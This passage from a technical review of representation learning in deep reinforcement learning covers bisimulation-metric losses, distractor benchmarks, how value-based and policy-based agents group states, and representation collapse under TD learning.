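If an encoder merges two states that need different actions, no head can act correctly in both, so the agent loses reward and the resulting errors push the encoder to separate them. But no error pushes the encoder to merge equivalent states that it has separated, because a head can give both the same output without losing reward.

More formally, let J(φ) be the highest expected return of any policy that sees only φ(x). If φ′ contains everything in φ plus something extra, then

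J(φ′) ≥ J(φ)

because a policy can always ignore the extra part. Reward therefore penalises missing information but doesn't by itself penalise surplus information. Surplus can still do harm during training. As Echchahed and Castro put it, too little information prevents the agent from reaching the optimal policy, while too much can slow learning and hinder convergence. An agent may also come to rely on details that happened to go with reward in its training data. But if an encoder discards what it doesn't need, the pressure must come from limited capacity, from the dynamics of training or from an added loss.

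Encoders often have more capacity than they appear to. The 512 numbers in DQN's representation take up 2,048 bytes at the usual precision, 16 times the Atari console's entire memory, so the vector's size alone doesn't force the network to discard anything about the game. Freed and colleagues limit capacity deliberately. Their encoder outputs a vector of length 1 and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, which blurs fine distinctions. They prove that their training objective favours representations that suffice to predict rewards and future representations, but note that an encoder that kept the full history would also suffice. The pressure to discard information comes from the noisy, limited vector, which their theory doesn't cover.

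Training can remove surplus information from some networks and leave it in others. In the earlier coin example, the encoder had one feature and a fixed head weight, so it could predict the rewards accurately only by dropping the background. If the encoder had had a second feature for the background, the head could have learned to ignore that feature, and the background would have stayed readable.

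Added losses can train an encoder to discard information the task doesn't need. In *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) split the representation into "content" and "style" and pass only the content to the policy. They alter each training image with random filters or by overlaying another picture. One loss requires the content to stay the same after the alteration. Another trains the model to rebuild the original representation from the altered image's content and the original's style. The last trains it to predict the next content from the current content and the action. None of these losses includes the reward, so they depend on the researchers choosing alterations that don't matter for the task. If colour determined the reward, a filter that changes colours would teach the encoder to discard something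 the agent needs.

### Turning similarity into a loss

Bisimulation offers a way to bring reward into the added loss. Exact bisimulation is too strict for images, because a tiny difference in reward is enough to separate two states. The *bisimulation metric* replaces the yes-or-no test with a distance:

d(s, t) = max over a of [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ W(P(·|s, a), P(·|t, a)) ]

W is the Wasserstein or "earth mover's" distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one next-state distribution into the other. That distance is measured with d, so the definition of d is recursive, like that of a value function. Two states are at distance 0 exactly when they are bisimilar.

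In the earlier example, u differs from the end of the episode by a reward of 1, so their distance is 1. The distance between s and t is then 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, although both have a value of 0.9. The optimal values of two states differ by at most d, so nearby states have similar values, but states with equal values can be far apart.

*Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2020) also bounds the error in the optimal values when an agent merges states within a distance ε. Its version of the metric weights the reward difference by 1 − c and the next-state distance by c, and the bound is 2ε / ((1 − γ)(1 − c)). With γ and c both at 0.99, this is 20,000ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value exceeds 100 and the largest possible distance is 1, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.005.

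The maximum over actions is intractable when actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints. It also counts differences that arise only after actions the agent would never take, which is why *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the metric overly pessimistic. Later versions of the metric therefore compare states only under the agent's current policy. This weakens the guarantee, because a policy that reacts to the background can make two otherwise equivalent states lead to different outcomes.

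Zhang and colleagues built this idea into Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC). It pairs up stored steps i and j at random, encodes their images as z_i and z_j, and trains the encoder to reduce

( ‖z_i − z_j‖₁ − |r_i − r_j| − γ W₂(P̂(·|z_i, a_i), P̂(·|z_j, a_j)) )²

P̂ is a learned model that predicts the next vector as a Gaussian distribution. W₂ is a variant of the Wasserstein distance that has a simple formula for Gaussians. When each dimension varies independently, it is the square root of the sum of the squared distance between their means and the squared distance between their standard deviations. If the two rewards are 1 and 0, the predictions lie 2 apart and γ is 0.99, the target distance is 1 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.98. If two images show the same pose against different backgrounds and the agent took the same action, the target should be close to 0, and the loss pulls their vectors together.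 The critic's error also trains the encoder.

Pablo Samuel Castro and colleagues removed the need for a transition model in *MICo* (2021). Their distance under a policy is

u(x, y) = |r_x − r_y| + γ E[u(x′, y′)]

where x′ and y′ are next states drawn independently. The loss can use the next images in the replay memory directly, with an older copy of the encoder supplying the target, as in DQN. The price is that a state can be at a nonzero distance from itself. If a state leads to A or B with equal probability, and A and B are 1 apart but each at distance 0 from itself, two independent draws differ half the time. With γ = 0.9, the state's distance to itself is 0.45, where the Wasserstein distance would give 0. MICo accommodates this by computing u from the lengths of the two vectors as well as the angle between them. Adding the loss to several agents gave strong results on Atari games.

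Unlike training on reward alone, training with these losses can also make an encoder discard too much. If every reward so far has been zero, an encoder that gives all images the same vector makes the DBC loss zero. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong address sparse and constant rewards in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021). Their additions include a limit on the size of the representation, an extra reward for exploration and a task of predicting which action led from one image to the next.

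### Tests with distracting backgrounds

Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on simulated bodies with natural videos playing behind them. DBC clearly beat agents that learned by reconstructing or contrasting images, although a reconstruction-based agent was generally best on plain backgrounds. In a driving simulator, DBC travelled 179 metres per episode, compared with 123 for standard soft actor-critic (SAC), which has no added loss. DeepMDP, which adds predictions of the reward and of the next representation, travelled 107 metres, but its crashes were less severe. The driving results come from only three training runs per method.

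The advantage did not hold up in a much larger test. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compared five methods based on such distances with SAC and DeepMDP in 370 task configurations, including 14 image-based tasks with six kinds of background. DBC was consistently the worst. A newer metric-based method, RAP, did best on most image tasks, but SAC and DeepMDP were competitive. The grey-scale videos used in most earlier studies were hardly more difficult than a plain background, so success on them is weak evidence that an encoder filters out distractions. Independent random noise in every background pixel was the hardest condition.

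A high return doesn't show which part of a method filtered out the noise, so Luo and colleagues also measured the filtering directly:

DF = (N − P) / (N + P)

P is the average distance between representations of the same task state with different noise, and N is the average distance between representations of randomly chosen observations. A perfect filter scores 1, and an encoder that ignores the task state scores about 0. They then trained a separate encoder on the metric loss alone, using data from a SAC agent. It filtered out some noise, but less than an encoder trained only to predict its own next representation. Adding a metric loss to that prediction task generally brought no further improvement. This experiment used six tasks with noisy lists of numbers as input, so the results may not hold for images.

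An earlier comparison on images supports the same conclusion. Luo and colleagues report that the simple baseline in *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* (2021), which adds reward and transition prediction to SAC, outperformed DBC, possibly because random noise is hard to predict and leaving it out of the representation makes prediction easier. They also list several gaps between the theory of the metrics and their use. The distances are defined for the current policy, but the rewards come from data collected by earlier policies. The transition model is also only approximate, and other losses train the same encoder.

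Freed and colleagues' results show that the idea of bisimulation can still be useful without a distance loss. Their method, VIBES, learns a model of the task and trains its policy on imagined play. Its representation has to predict the reward, and also the next representation as accurately as a second network, the adversary, that sees the full history. The test combined changing body colours, a shifting camera and background videos that the agents hadn't seen in training. The scores are averages over six tasks, each with a maximum of 1,000.

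| Agent | Mean score |
|---|---|
| DBC | 68 |
| DreamerV3, which reconstructs images | 277 |
| VIBES with image reconstruction in place of the adversary | 417 |
| HRSSM, another bisimulation-based method | 599 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 |
| VIBES | 701 |

When Freed and colleagues removed the adversary, leaving only the prediction of rewards and next representations, most of the gain over image reconstruction remained. This agrees with DeepMDP's strong results in the larger study.

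A second experiment, with a robot arm in front of 88 indoor scenes, shows that an encoder can retain irrelevant information without losing reward. For each image, Freed and colleagues found the five nearest neighbours in the representation, leaving out images from the same episode. In the cube-lifting task, 41% of DreamerV3's neighbours shared the image's background, compared with 8% for VIBES and about 1% expected by chance. Yet DreamerV3 scored 607 and VIBES 562, a difference that was not statistically significant. DreamerV3 had about three times as many parameters, so it had enough capacity to represent the room as well as the cube.

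## Do learning values and learning actions produce different representations?

Learning values and learning actions could lead an encoder to group images differently, because two states can have the same value but require different actions, or require the same action but have different values. Researchers have tested this by comparing DQN with PPO, and by giving the actor and critic of one agent separate encoders. In both tests, value learning produced representations that emphasised future reward, while action learning produced ones that emphasised the next action. However, the tests cover only a few algorithms, and the difference between DQN and PPO is much clearer in a small maze than in Pong.

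### DQN and PPO in a labyrinth

In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung trained DQN and PPO on a maze modelled on one used to study navigation in mice. The route to the goal involves six choices between two corridors. The agent sees the maze from above and can move up, down, left or right. The reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, and an episode ends after 200 steps if the agent hasn't reached the goal. Both agents used the same encoder design, with two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers of 128 units. PPO's actor and critic shared an encoder. Both agents trained until they solved the maze consistently.

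The maze is simple enough to compute two groupings of its states exactly. The first groups states that are equivalent under an MDP homomorphism, meaning they play the same role in the task once the actions are relabelled. Two matching dead ends off the same wrong turning are an example. The second groups all states with the same best action, such as every square where the agent should go up.

Halvagal and colleagues recorded the vector for every state, subtracted the average vector μ, and computed the cosine similarity of every pair:

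sim(x, y) = (φ(x) − μ) · (φ(y) − μ) / (‖φ(x) − μ‖ ‖φ(y) − μ‖)

The similarity is 1 if the two centred vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The researchers then averaged the similarity within each grouping and compared it with the average over all pairs, before and after training.

After training, DQN's vectors were similar for equivalent states but much less so for states that only shared a best action. PPO showed the reverse. In DQN, the grouping of equivalent states appeared in the later layers and was stronger for states deeper in the maze. In PPO, the grouping by action appeared at every depth and even in the critic's head. PPO's critic also learned a less accurate value function than DQN did.

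The paper concludes that the actor's training signal dominated the critic's in PPO's shared encoder. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the critic's signal can also dominate, producing a shared representation that predicts values well but is poor for improving the policy. The PPO result may therefore depend on the constant that weights the critic's error, which the experiment did not vary.

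Early in training, similarity rose between almost all pairs of states in both networks. It then stayed high mainly for equivalent pairs in DQN and for same-action pairs in PPO. These patterns appeared before performance peaked, so they did not come from refining a policy that already worked.

### Overlap between the two groupings

In the labyrinth, 2.4% of all pairs of states are equivalent and 30% share a best action. Of the equivalent pairs, 62% also share a best action, but these pairs with both properties make up only 5% of the same-action pairs. That is too few to explain PPO's high similarity for same-action pairs.

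The same figures show how much an encoder with one grouping would also appear to have the other. The table below gives the average similarity for two hypothetical encoders.

| Imaginary encoder | All pairs | Equivalent pairs | Same-action pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity 1 for equivalent pairs, 0 for the rest | 0.024 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Similarity 1 for same-action pairs, 0 for the rest | 0.30 | 0.62 | 1 |

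Halvagal and colleagues attribute DQN's slight similarity for same-action pairs to the overlap, but the first row suggests that the overlap would add very little. The effect in the other direction is larger, as the second row shows, because an encoder that grouped states purely by action would also make equivalent pairs about twice as similar as the average pair. In PPO, equivalent pairs stayed close to the average, so grouping by action can't fully describe its representation.

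The labyrinth also can't show whether DQN learned the maze's symmetry or only how far each state is from the goal. Equivalent states always have the same optimal value, and the paper notes that in this maze the value function produces the same groups as the homomorphism. A better test would include states that are equally far from the goal but not equivalent.

### Separating the objective from the data

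The difference could also come from the data, since DQN trains on replayed play and PPO only on fresh play. To find out whether the objective or the data mattered, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third agent with Deep SARSA, which learns action values like DQN but from fresh play like PPO. Its target for Q(x, a) is

r + γ Q(x′, a′)

where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. DQN uses the best available action instead.

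| Algorithm | What it learns | Training data | States with similar vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Action values | Replayed play | Equivalent states |
| Deep SARSA | Action values | Fresh play | Equivalent states |
| PPO | A policy, with a critic | Fresh play | States with the same best action |

Deep SARSA's representation resembled DQN's. In both, similarity rose moderately for same-action pairs, but less than in PPO. Training on fresh play is therefore not enough to produce PPO's grouping by action, which suggests that the learning objective is the main cause.

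The SARSA control may have changed the reward as well as the algorithm, which would weaken the comparison. Halvagal and colleagues used a smaller maze with four choices and random starting positions for this experiment, and they added a shaping reward based on the distance to the goal to help SARSA learn. This kind of shaping doesn't change which actions are best, but it gives the encoder information about distance at every step, and equivalent states are equally far from the goal. They retrained DQN and PPO on the smaller maze with random starts, but they don't mention giving either one the shaping reward.

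### Cartpole, Pong and Breakout

Exact groupings are impractical to compute for most games, so Halvagal and colleagues used mirror images as a substitute in two further tests. In Cartpole, an agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right, and its input is four numbers rather than an image. The researchers took 500 random states and their left-right reflections. In both DQN and PPO, states had similar vectors when the agent chose the same action in them, and negative similarity when it chose different actions. Only in DQN were mirrored states more alike than random pairs. A shared action can't explain this, because mirrored states normally need opposite pushes. Cartpole therefore reproduced only half of the labyrinth result, since grouping by action was no longer specific to PPO.

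For Pong, the paper used networks from a public collection of trained agents and flipped the screen from top to bottom. In DQN, mirrored screens produced slightly more similar activations than random pairs did, but screens with the same chosen action did not. In PPO, same-action screens produced more similar activations, but only in the later layers and most clearly in the actor's head. This PPO result is weak evidence about the encoder, since activations close to the output tend to be similar whenever the output is. The paper suggests that convolutional filters may represent a reflection of the whole screen poorly because each covers only a small patch. Mirror images are also only some of the equivalent pairs in either game.

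In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) found a clearer difference in Breakout with another method. They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms, all using the same convolutional network. DQN and QR-DQN, a variant that predicts the distribution of returns, are value-based. The other two algorithms were PPO and A2C, an older actor-critic method. They then added up the saliency on each object. By the end of training, the bricks accounted for about 60% of the saliency in the value-based agents and about 20% in the PPO and A2C agents.

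Beylier and colleagues found support for this result by changing the bricks' colour. The value-based agents then lost most of their score, while PPO and A2C played about as well as before. Skill doesn't explain the difference, since QR-DQN, a value-based agent, had scored about as highly as PPO and A2C before the change.

The remaining bricks determine how many points are still to be won, so a value-based agent should benefit from responding to them. But Beylier and colleagues partly attribute the difference to replay, which repeats rare and informative events, such as particular brick patterns, many times. In Breakout, the source of the data may therefore matter as well as the objective. Their study measured which objects affect the network, not which states it represents alike, so it doesn't contradict the SARSA result. Still, a control in a small maze can't rule out an effect of replay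 in Atari games.

### Separate encoders for the actor and critic

DQN and PPO differ in many details, so a closer comparison is between the actor and critic of a single agent, which train on the same play. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) explains why the two might need different features. In the game Ninja, two levels can open with essentially the same scene against different backgrounds. The best move in both is to go right, but a PPO agent took 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 10, so with a discount factor of 0.999 the opening scenes have different values, about 9.8 and 9.5.

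A critic can't predict this difference in value from the positions of the agent and the obstacles, only from something specific to the level, such as the background colour. If the actor uses the same encoder, it receives that feature too and may come to rely on it.

Garcin and colleagues measured what each encoder learns when the two are separate. They trained agents for 25 million steps on 200 levels of each game in Procgen, a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels. After training, they sampled 4,096 steps of play and estimated mutual information from the distances between nearest neighbours, a method that doesn't require training a second network. In the table, Z is the representation at one step and Z′ is the one at the next, A is the action taken between them, L is the level, and V is the return the agent went on to collect. The percentages compare each separate encoder with the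 shared encoder of an ordinary PPO agent.

| Measure | What it shows | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| I(Z; L) | How well the vector identifies the training level | −20% | +35% |
| I((Z, Z′); A) | How well two successive vectors reveal the action between them | +23% | −48% |
| I(Z; Z′) | How easy it is to tell successive vectors from unrelated ones | −96% | +324% |
| I(Z; V) | How well the vector predicts the return | +37% | +41% |

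The critic's encoder held about 1.7 times as much information about the level as the actor's, and less than half as much about the action. The actor's encoder held almost no information linking successive states, while the critic's held roughly 100 times as much. Only the amount of information about value was nearly the same in both. The amount of information about the level matters in practice because, as Garcin and colleagues prove, it limits how much worse an agent can do on new levels.

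Some of the difference in level information may come from the training schedule. On each batch of play, the shared encoder trained for three passes, the separate actor for one and the separate critic for nine. Extra passes give a network more chances to memorise its levels. Garcin and colleagues found that additional updates accounted for most of the increase in level information in another algorithm, PPG.

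However, extra passes don't readily explain why the critic's encoder contained less information about actions. In a second set of tasks, which used simulated bodies with videos playing over the image, the actor and critic each made a single pass. Garcin and colleagues describe the specialisation as systematic across both sets of tasks, so the number of passes probably doesn't fully explain it.

*Phasic Policy Gradient* (2020) introduced PPG as a compromise between shared and separate networks. PPG trains the policy in one phase and transfers useful features from the value function in another. In the version with separate encoders, the second phase trains the actor's encoder to predict values. Garcin and colleagues tested this version and a close variant, DCPG, and measured how much information about the level the encoder retained from the images.

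| Algorithm | Shared encoder | Separate actor encoder |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 65% | 52% |
| PPG | 70% | 76% |
| DCPG | 78% | 76% |

Only PPO's actor lost a substantial amount of level information. This fits the argument from Ninja, because PPG and DCPG keep training the actor's encoder to predict values after the two encoders have separated. The −20% in the earlier table therefore applies to PPO, not to actors in general.

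Separate encoders improve learning in some experiments but not in others. Raileanu and Fergus cite earlier experiments in which two plain separate networks learned far less well than a shared one. They attribute this to the policy's gradients, which are sparser and noisier than the critic's. In experiments by Garcin and colleagues, however, PPO with separate encoders outperformed a shared model with four times as many parameters.

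### An assembly line

Garcin and colleagues explain the specialisation by asking what the ideal encoder for each part would be. They define an ideal representation as one that allows the lowest possible loss with as few distinct vectors as possible. Their example is an agent that inspects components on an assembly line and must accept good ones and reject defective ones. Each correct decision earns a higher reward than a mistake, and accepting a defective component ends the episode. Levels differ in the number, type and order of the components.

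Suppose each correct decision earns 1, the discount is 0.9 and the agent makes no mistakes. With three parts left, the value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.

| Current part | Parts left, including this one | Best action | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 3 | Accept | 2.71 |
| Defective | 3 | Reject | 2.71 |
| Good | 1 | Accept | 1 |
| Defective | 1 | Reject | 1 |

The actor needs only two vectors, one for "accept" and one for "reject". The critic needs a different vector for each number of parts left, but it can use the same vector whether the current part is good or defective. An agent that saw only the critic's ideal vector couldn't tell whether the current part was defective. Its best policy would be to reject everything, because that keeps the episode from ending early.

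The example accounts for three of the four measurements. The number of parts left gives information about the level, since only a long level can have eight parts remaining. The actor's vector gives information about the level only to the extent that some levels have more defects than others. Only the actor's vector determines the action. The number of parts left falls by one at every step, so the critic's successive vectors are closely linked. If defects occur independently, "reject" gives no information about whether the next part is defective, so the actor's successive vectors are not linked.

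*A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports a similar problem with features learned from values. When agents learned policies using representations trained in advance, features trained on values worked poorly, and adding more of them didn't help. Features trained on a larger and more varied set of value predictions worked better.

Garcin and colleagues go further and argue that a shared encoder generally can't be ideal for both parts. Their argument depends on requiring an ideal representation to be as small as possible. With at most three parts left, a shared encoder could use six vectors, one for each combination of part quality and number left, and both heads could work perfectly. But six is more than either head needs, which becomes a problem if the encoder has too little capacity for both or if the actor starts to rely on details of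 the level. Separate encoders do well against much larger shared ones, which suggests that capacity is not the only problem.

An actor that needs only two vectors may still require a large network, because telling a defective part from a good one can take a lot of visual processing. Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro found in *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) that smaller actors generally performed worse and that their critics overfitted. One of the main reasons they identified was that the critics underestimated values, which led to poor data collection.

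### Why value information rose in both

The assembly line example doesn't explain why the actor's encoder contained 37% more value information after it was separated from the critic's. The actor's encoder no longer trains on value errors, so the critic can influence it only through the advantage.

Garcin and colleagues tested whether the actor's encoder had become better at extracting value information or the images themselves contained more of it. They found that the images contained more after the separation, while the encoder extracted about the same share. They calculated this share by dividing the value information in the representation by the value information in the images. It was 89% for the shared encoder and 90% for the separate actor's encoder, a difference well within the margin of error. When they added the MICo loss to the critic alone, the value information in the images again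 rose in most cases.

The actor's gain therefore came mainly from a change in how the agent played. The other percentages can also reflect changes in both the encoder and the images. Level identity is an exception, because the agent doesn't control which level it plays.

### Why the studies agree

The training signals may explain why DQN resembles the critic and PPO resembles the actor. A value head has to predict how far away the goal is, whereas a policy head only compares actions with each other and gains nothing directly from that information. With a discount of 0.99, a state 10 steps from a reward of 1 is worth 0.914, and a state 40 steps away is worth 0.676. A first step in the wrong direction from the nearer state adds two steps and reduces the return to 0.895. The two states therefore differ in value by 0.238, but the right and wrong actions differ by only 0.018. Most of the error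 that DQN has to remove is about distance, even though its choice of action depends on the smaller difference.

Training on actions can also group images by action without any reward. *Control-oriented Clustering of Visual Latent Representation* (Qi, Yin and Yang, 2024) trained a network to copy an expert's choices in Lunar Lander, a game with four actions. During training, the encoder's vectors gathered into four tight, evenly spaced clusters, one for each action. PPO's update resembles this copying, except that it weights each action by its advantage, so PPO may cluster images in a similar way.

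The grouping is less obvious when actions are continuous. In tasks that involved pushing and stacking blocks, Qi and colleagues found that images clustered by the direction in which the block still had to move and turn. They found no such clusters when they grouped images by similar movements. A robot's encoder trained on actions may therefore group images by their immediate goal rather than by the exact movement.

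### Limits of the evidence

The labyrinth results show what a representation emphasises, not everything it contains. DQN's output layer chooses the right action from the last vector, so that vector must contain enough information to identify the action, even if states with the same best action don't have similar vectors overall. Garcin and colleagues measured information directly, and their separate critic doesn't have to identify the best action. Their results are therefore better evidence that an encoder can lose information its head doesn't use.

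Halvagal and colleagues also relied on cosine similarity alone, which ignores the length of the centred vectors. Suppose an encoder represents value along a single direction and four states have the values 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. Subtracting the average leaves 0.4, 0.3, −0.3 and −0.4. The first two states then have a similarity of exactly 1, although their values differ. Halvagal and colleagues acknowledge that CKA or mutual information might give different results.

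The range of algorithms is narrow as well. The labyrinth experiments covered DQN, Deep SARSA and PPO, and Garcin and colleagues tested PPO and two extensions of it, PPG and DCPG. Neither study included soft actor-critic, which would be a useful test because it has both an actor and a critic but trains on replayed data. Model-based agents, which learn to predict what happens next, also remain untested.

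Halvagal and colleagues say that no formal theory yet predicts which symmetries an algorithm will learn. The ideal representations in the assembly-line example show what each part needs, but they don't show that gradient descent will find them. A full theory would also have to explain why DQN grouped states strongly by action in Cartpole but not in the labyrinth.

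## Is reward alone enough to form a good representation?

Agents have learned to play many Atari games from pixels using reward as their only training signal. But the representations they form are often narrow, and can collapse when rewards are rare. TD learning helps a little because it trains each value estimate towards the next one, which captures some information about which states follow which. Many agents also train on auxiliary tasks, extra predictions that give the encoder something to learn from on every frame.

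### What TD learning picks up without reward

Suppose an agent stores a separate value estimate for each state, follows a fixed policy and learns in very small steps. Let V(t) be the list of estimates after training for time t, P the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, and V* the policy's true value function. Lyle and Rowland solve the TD updates exactly:

V(t) = exp(−t(I − γP)) (V(0) − V*) + V*

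Here I is the identity matrix and exp is the matrix exponential. The initial error, V(0) − V*, shrinks to zero, but some parts of it shrink faster than others. If multiplying a pattern of values by P only rescales it by a factor λ, the part of the error with that pattern shrinks at the rate 1 − γλ. Patterns that persist from one step to the next have λ close to 1, so they shrink most slowly.

Take two states with no reward, so that V* is zero. From either state, the agent moves to each of the two with probability 0.5. The discount is 0.9, and the starting estimates are (1, 0). These split into an average, (0.5, 0.5), and a difference, (0.5, −0.5). P leaves the average unchanged, so it shrinks at a rate of only 0.1. P turns the difference into zero, so it shrinks at a rate of 1:

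V(t) = e^(−0.1t) (0.5, 0.5) + e^(−t) (0.5, −0.5)

An agent can also wait until the end of an episode and train each estimate towards the full return it collected. Every return here is 0, so both estimates shrink towards 0 at a rate of 1.

| Training time | TD learning | Learning from full returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (0.636, 0.268) | (0.368, 0) |
| 5 | (0.307, 0.300) | (0.007, 0) |

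The gap between the two states' estimates is the same under both methods at every moment. Under TD learning, however, the gap soon becomes tiny compared with the estimates, so the states look alike. They have the same future, and the agent has learned this without receiving any reward. Learning from full returns only scales down the arbitrary starting values.

A larger example shows how this can reveal the layout of an environment. Suppose there are two rooms with two states each. At every step the agent stays in its room with probability 0.9, and it is equally likely to land on either state of the room it ends up in. With starting estimates of (1, 0, 0, 0), TD learning reaches about (0.217, 0.210, 0.090, 0.090) at time 5. The estimates now differ mainly by room, but this difference eventually fades too, leaving the same estimate for every state. Lyle and Rowland prove that several value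 functions with different starting points retain more, because together they line up with several of the most persistent patterns.

### From values to features

For a deep agent, let Φ be the table of features, with one row per state, and w the head weights, so that V = Φw. Written for all states at once, the earlier updates to the features and the head weights become

dΦ/dt = α (R + γPΦw − Φw) wᵀ

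dw/dt = β Φᵀ (R + γPΦw − Φw)

where R lists the expected rewards, α and β are the learning rates, and the term in brackets is the TD error in each state. The first equation multiplies this error by w, so the features stop changing if rare rewards drive the head weights to zero, as described earlier.

Training can also shrink the features instead of the weights. Consider a single state that always leads back to itself, with no reward, one feature φ, one weight w, a discount of 0.9 and equal learning rates of 1. The equations reduce to

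dφ/dt = −0.1 φw²

dw/dt = −0.1 φ²w

The squares of the feature φ and the weight w fall at the same speed, so φ² − w² never changes. If φ starts at 2 and w at 1, the weight falls to zero and the feature stops at √3, or about 1.73. The agent can still recover when a reward arrives, because the weight's update depends on the feature, which is not zero. If φ starts at 1 and w at 2, the feature falls to zero and loses whatever it represented.

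More heads make the second outcome more likely. Lyle and Rowland analyse an agent with a very large number of value heads, which all predict the same return and have fixed random weights. Without reward, each feature follows the same equation as V in the two-state example. States with similar futures first develop similar features, and then every feature shrinks to zero. With reward, every feature ends up as a multiple of the value function in one version of the analysis. That representation predicts the return perfectly but has only one independent direction, so it is of little use if the policy or the reward changes.

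The outcome also depends on how quickly the heads learn. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning*, Tang and Munos (2023) study heads that learn fast enough to always have the best weights for the current features. They prove that ΦᵀΦ then stays constant, so the features can rotate but can't shrink or merge. This rules out collapse, but it doesn't guarantee that the features become useful. Without reward, the best weights are zero, so the features keep their random starting values. On Atari, they found that giving the heads a higher learning rate usually made agents worse, apparently because the heads did much of the learning and left less of the error to train the encoder.

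### Which features TD learning finds

Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, examine what a small set of d features comes to represent when a network uses it to predict many returns at once. In their main case there is one prediction per state, for an artificial reward of 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else. The answer depends on the learning method:

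- Learning from full returns finds the d directions that best reconstruct the whole table of predictions, (I − γP)⁻¹. These are its top left singular vectors.
- TD learning tends towards a set of d patterns that P turns into combinations of one another, known as an invariant subspace of P. It favours the most persistent patterns.

The two answers are the same if P is symmetric, meaning that the agent is as likely to move from s to t as from t to s. In most environments, P is not symmetric and the answers differ. For example, a falling object rarely rises again.

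The result for TD learning is only partly proved. Le Lan and colleagues show that training will not settle on less persistent patterns, assuming that P has a full set of real eigenvectors, all states count equally and the head weights are always optimal. In simulations of 30 random 50-state tasks, both methods reached the predicted features.

When P has complex eigenvalues, TD features may never settle. Suppose state 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 to state 3, and state 3 back to state 1, and the network has two features. Let the first be the most persistent pattern, the constant (1, 1, 1), and the second be (1, 0, −1). One step later, the second feature's values are (0, −1, 1), which no combination of the two features can produce. Any other second feature has the same problem, so training rotates the features forever.

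This instability doesn't harm value prediction. Le Lan and colleagues prove that when the agent learns its main value function by TD, all the rotating representations give the same average error over random reward functions, because the head weights rotate along with the features. However, a probe fitted to one saved copy of the network might fail on a later copy that predicts values equally well.

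### Collapse when rewards are rare

These results all assume a table of features that can change freely for each state. In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) looked for collapse in real Atari agents. They recorded the last hidden layer's response to thousands of frames and counted the singular values above a fixed threshold of 0.01. Unlike most versions of effective rank, this count falls when all the features shrink together.

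In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, several agents' representations collapsed, most severely in QR-DQN, which predicts many points of the distribution of returns. This fits the theory, since without reward many heads all push the features towards zero. The network's ReLU units can worsen the collapse, because a unit whose input has become negative for every image outputs zero and receives no gradient. Something similar may explain why PPO agents that never scored in this game had less informative features than an untrained network in the probing study by Anand and colleagues.

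Lyle and colleagues also made Pong sparser by removing the penalty for losing a point. In one run, the representation's rank collapsed early, and the agent began to improve only after the rank had recovered. In games where Rainbow, a stronger variant of DQN, stays below human level, agents with low-rank representations scored less than half the human average, while those with high-rank representations tended to do better. They concluded that a sufficiently high rank appears necessary for progress but doesn't guarantee it.

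Agents can also lose *plasticity*, the ability to learn new targets. They need this ability because their value targets change whenever their policy improves or they discover a new reward. Lyle and colleagues measured it by taking saved copies of agents from different stages of training and training each one to match the outputs of a random network. In most games, later copies were modestly worse at this. In a simpler test, the researchers trained networks on 30 successive sets of random labels for 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Small networks became worse at fitting new labels, but very large ones improved.

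Their remedy, Initial Feature Regularization (InFeR), adds a few extra output heads g_i to the network and saves a copy of its starting weights, θ₀. During training it penalises

Σ_i (g_i(x; θ) − β g_i(x; θ₀))²

where θ is the current set of weights. The extra heads must keep reproducing their original outputs, scaled up by a factor β, so the features they depend on can't disappear. With ten heads and β = 100, InFeR improved Rainbow's overall results on 57 games, with a striking gain in Montezuma's Revenge. Double DQN, a variant of DQN that explores only by making occasional random moves, had never scored in that game. With InFeR, it overtook standard Rainbow late in training. Poor exploration therefore can't be the only reason these agents fail.

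InFeR slowed learning in some other games, including Asteroids and James Bond. Doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced this disadvantage and sometimes reversed it, which suggests that the preserved features had been using capacity the agent needed. Attaching the outputs of a separate random network to the agent's features did not help, so the benefit comes from how the penalty affects training throughout the network, not from the random features themselves.

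### Does a low rank cause poor performance?

*An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL* (Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) tested the link between rank and performance on a much larger scale, using agents that learn from recorded play. Over a narrow range of settings, DQN agents with a higher effective rank scored better on Atari. With more models and a wider range of settings, the correlation disappeared and almost reversed. Some agents with a collapsed rank scored as well as the best in the narrow range, and some with a high rank scored poorly.

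Gulcehre and colleagues compared agents with ranks above and below the median in the games Asterix and Gravitar. The table shows the difference in normalised score, which depended heavily on the activation function.

| Activation function | Asterix | Gravitar |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.09 | 1.15 |
| tanh | 0.01 | 0.19 |

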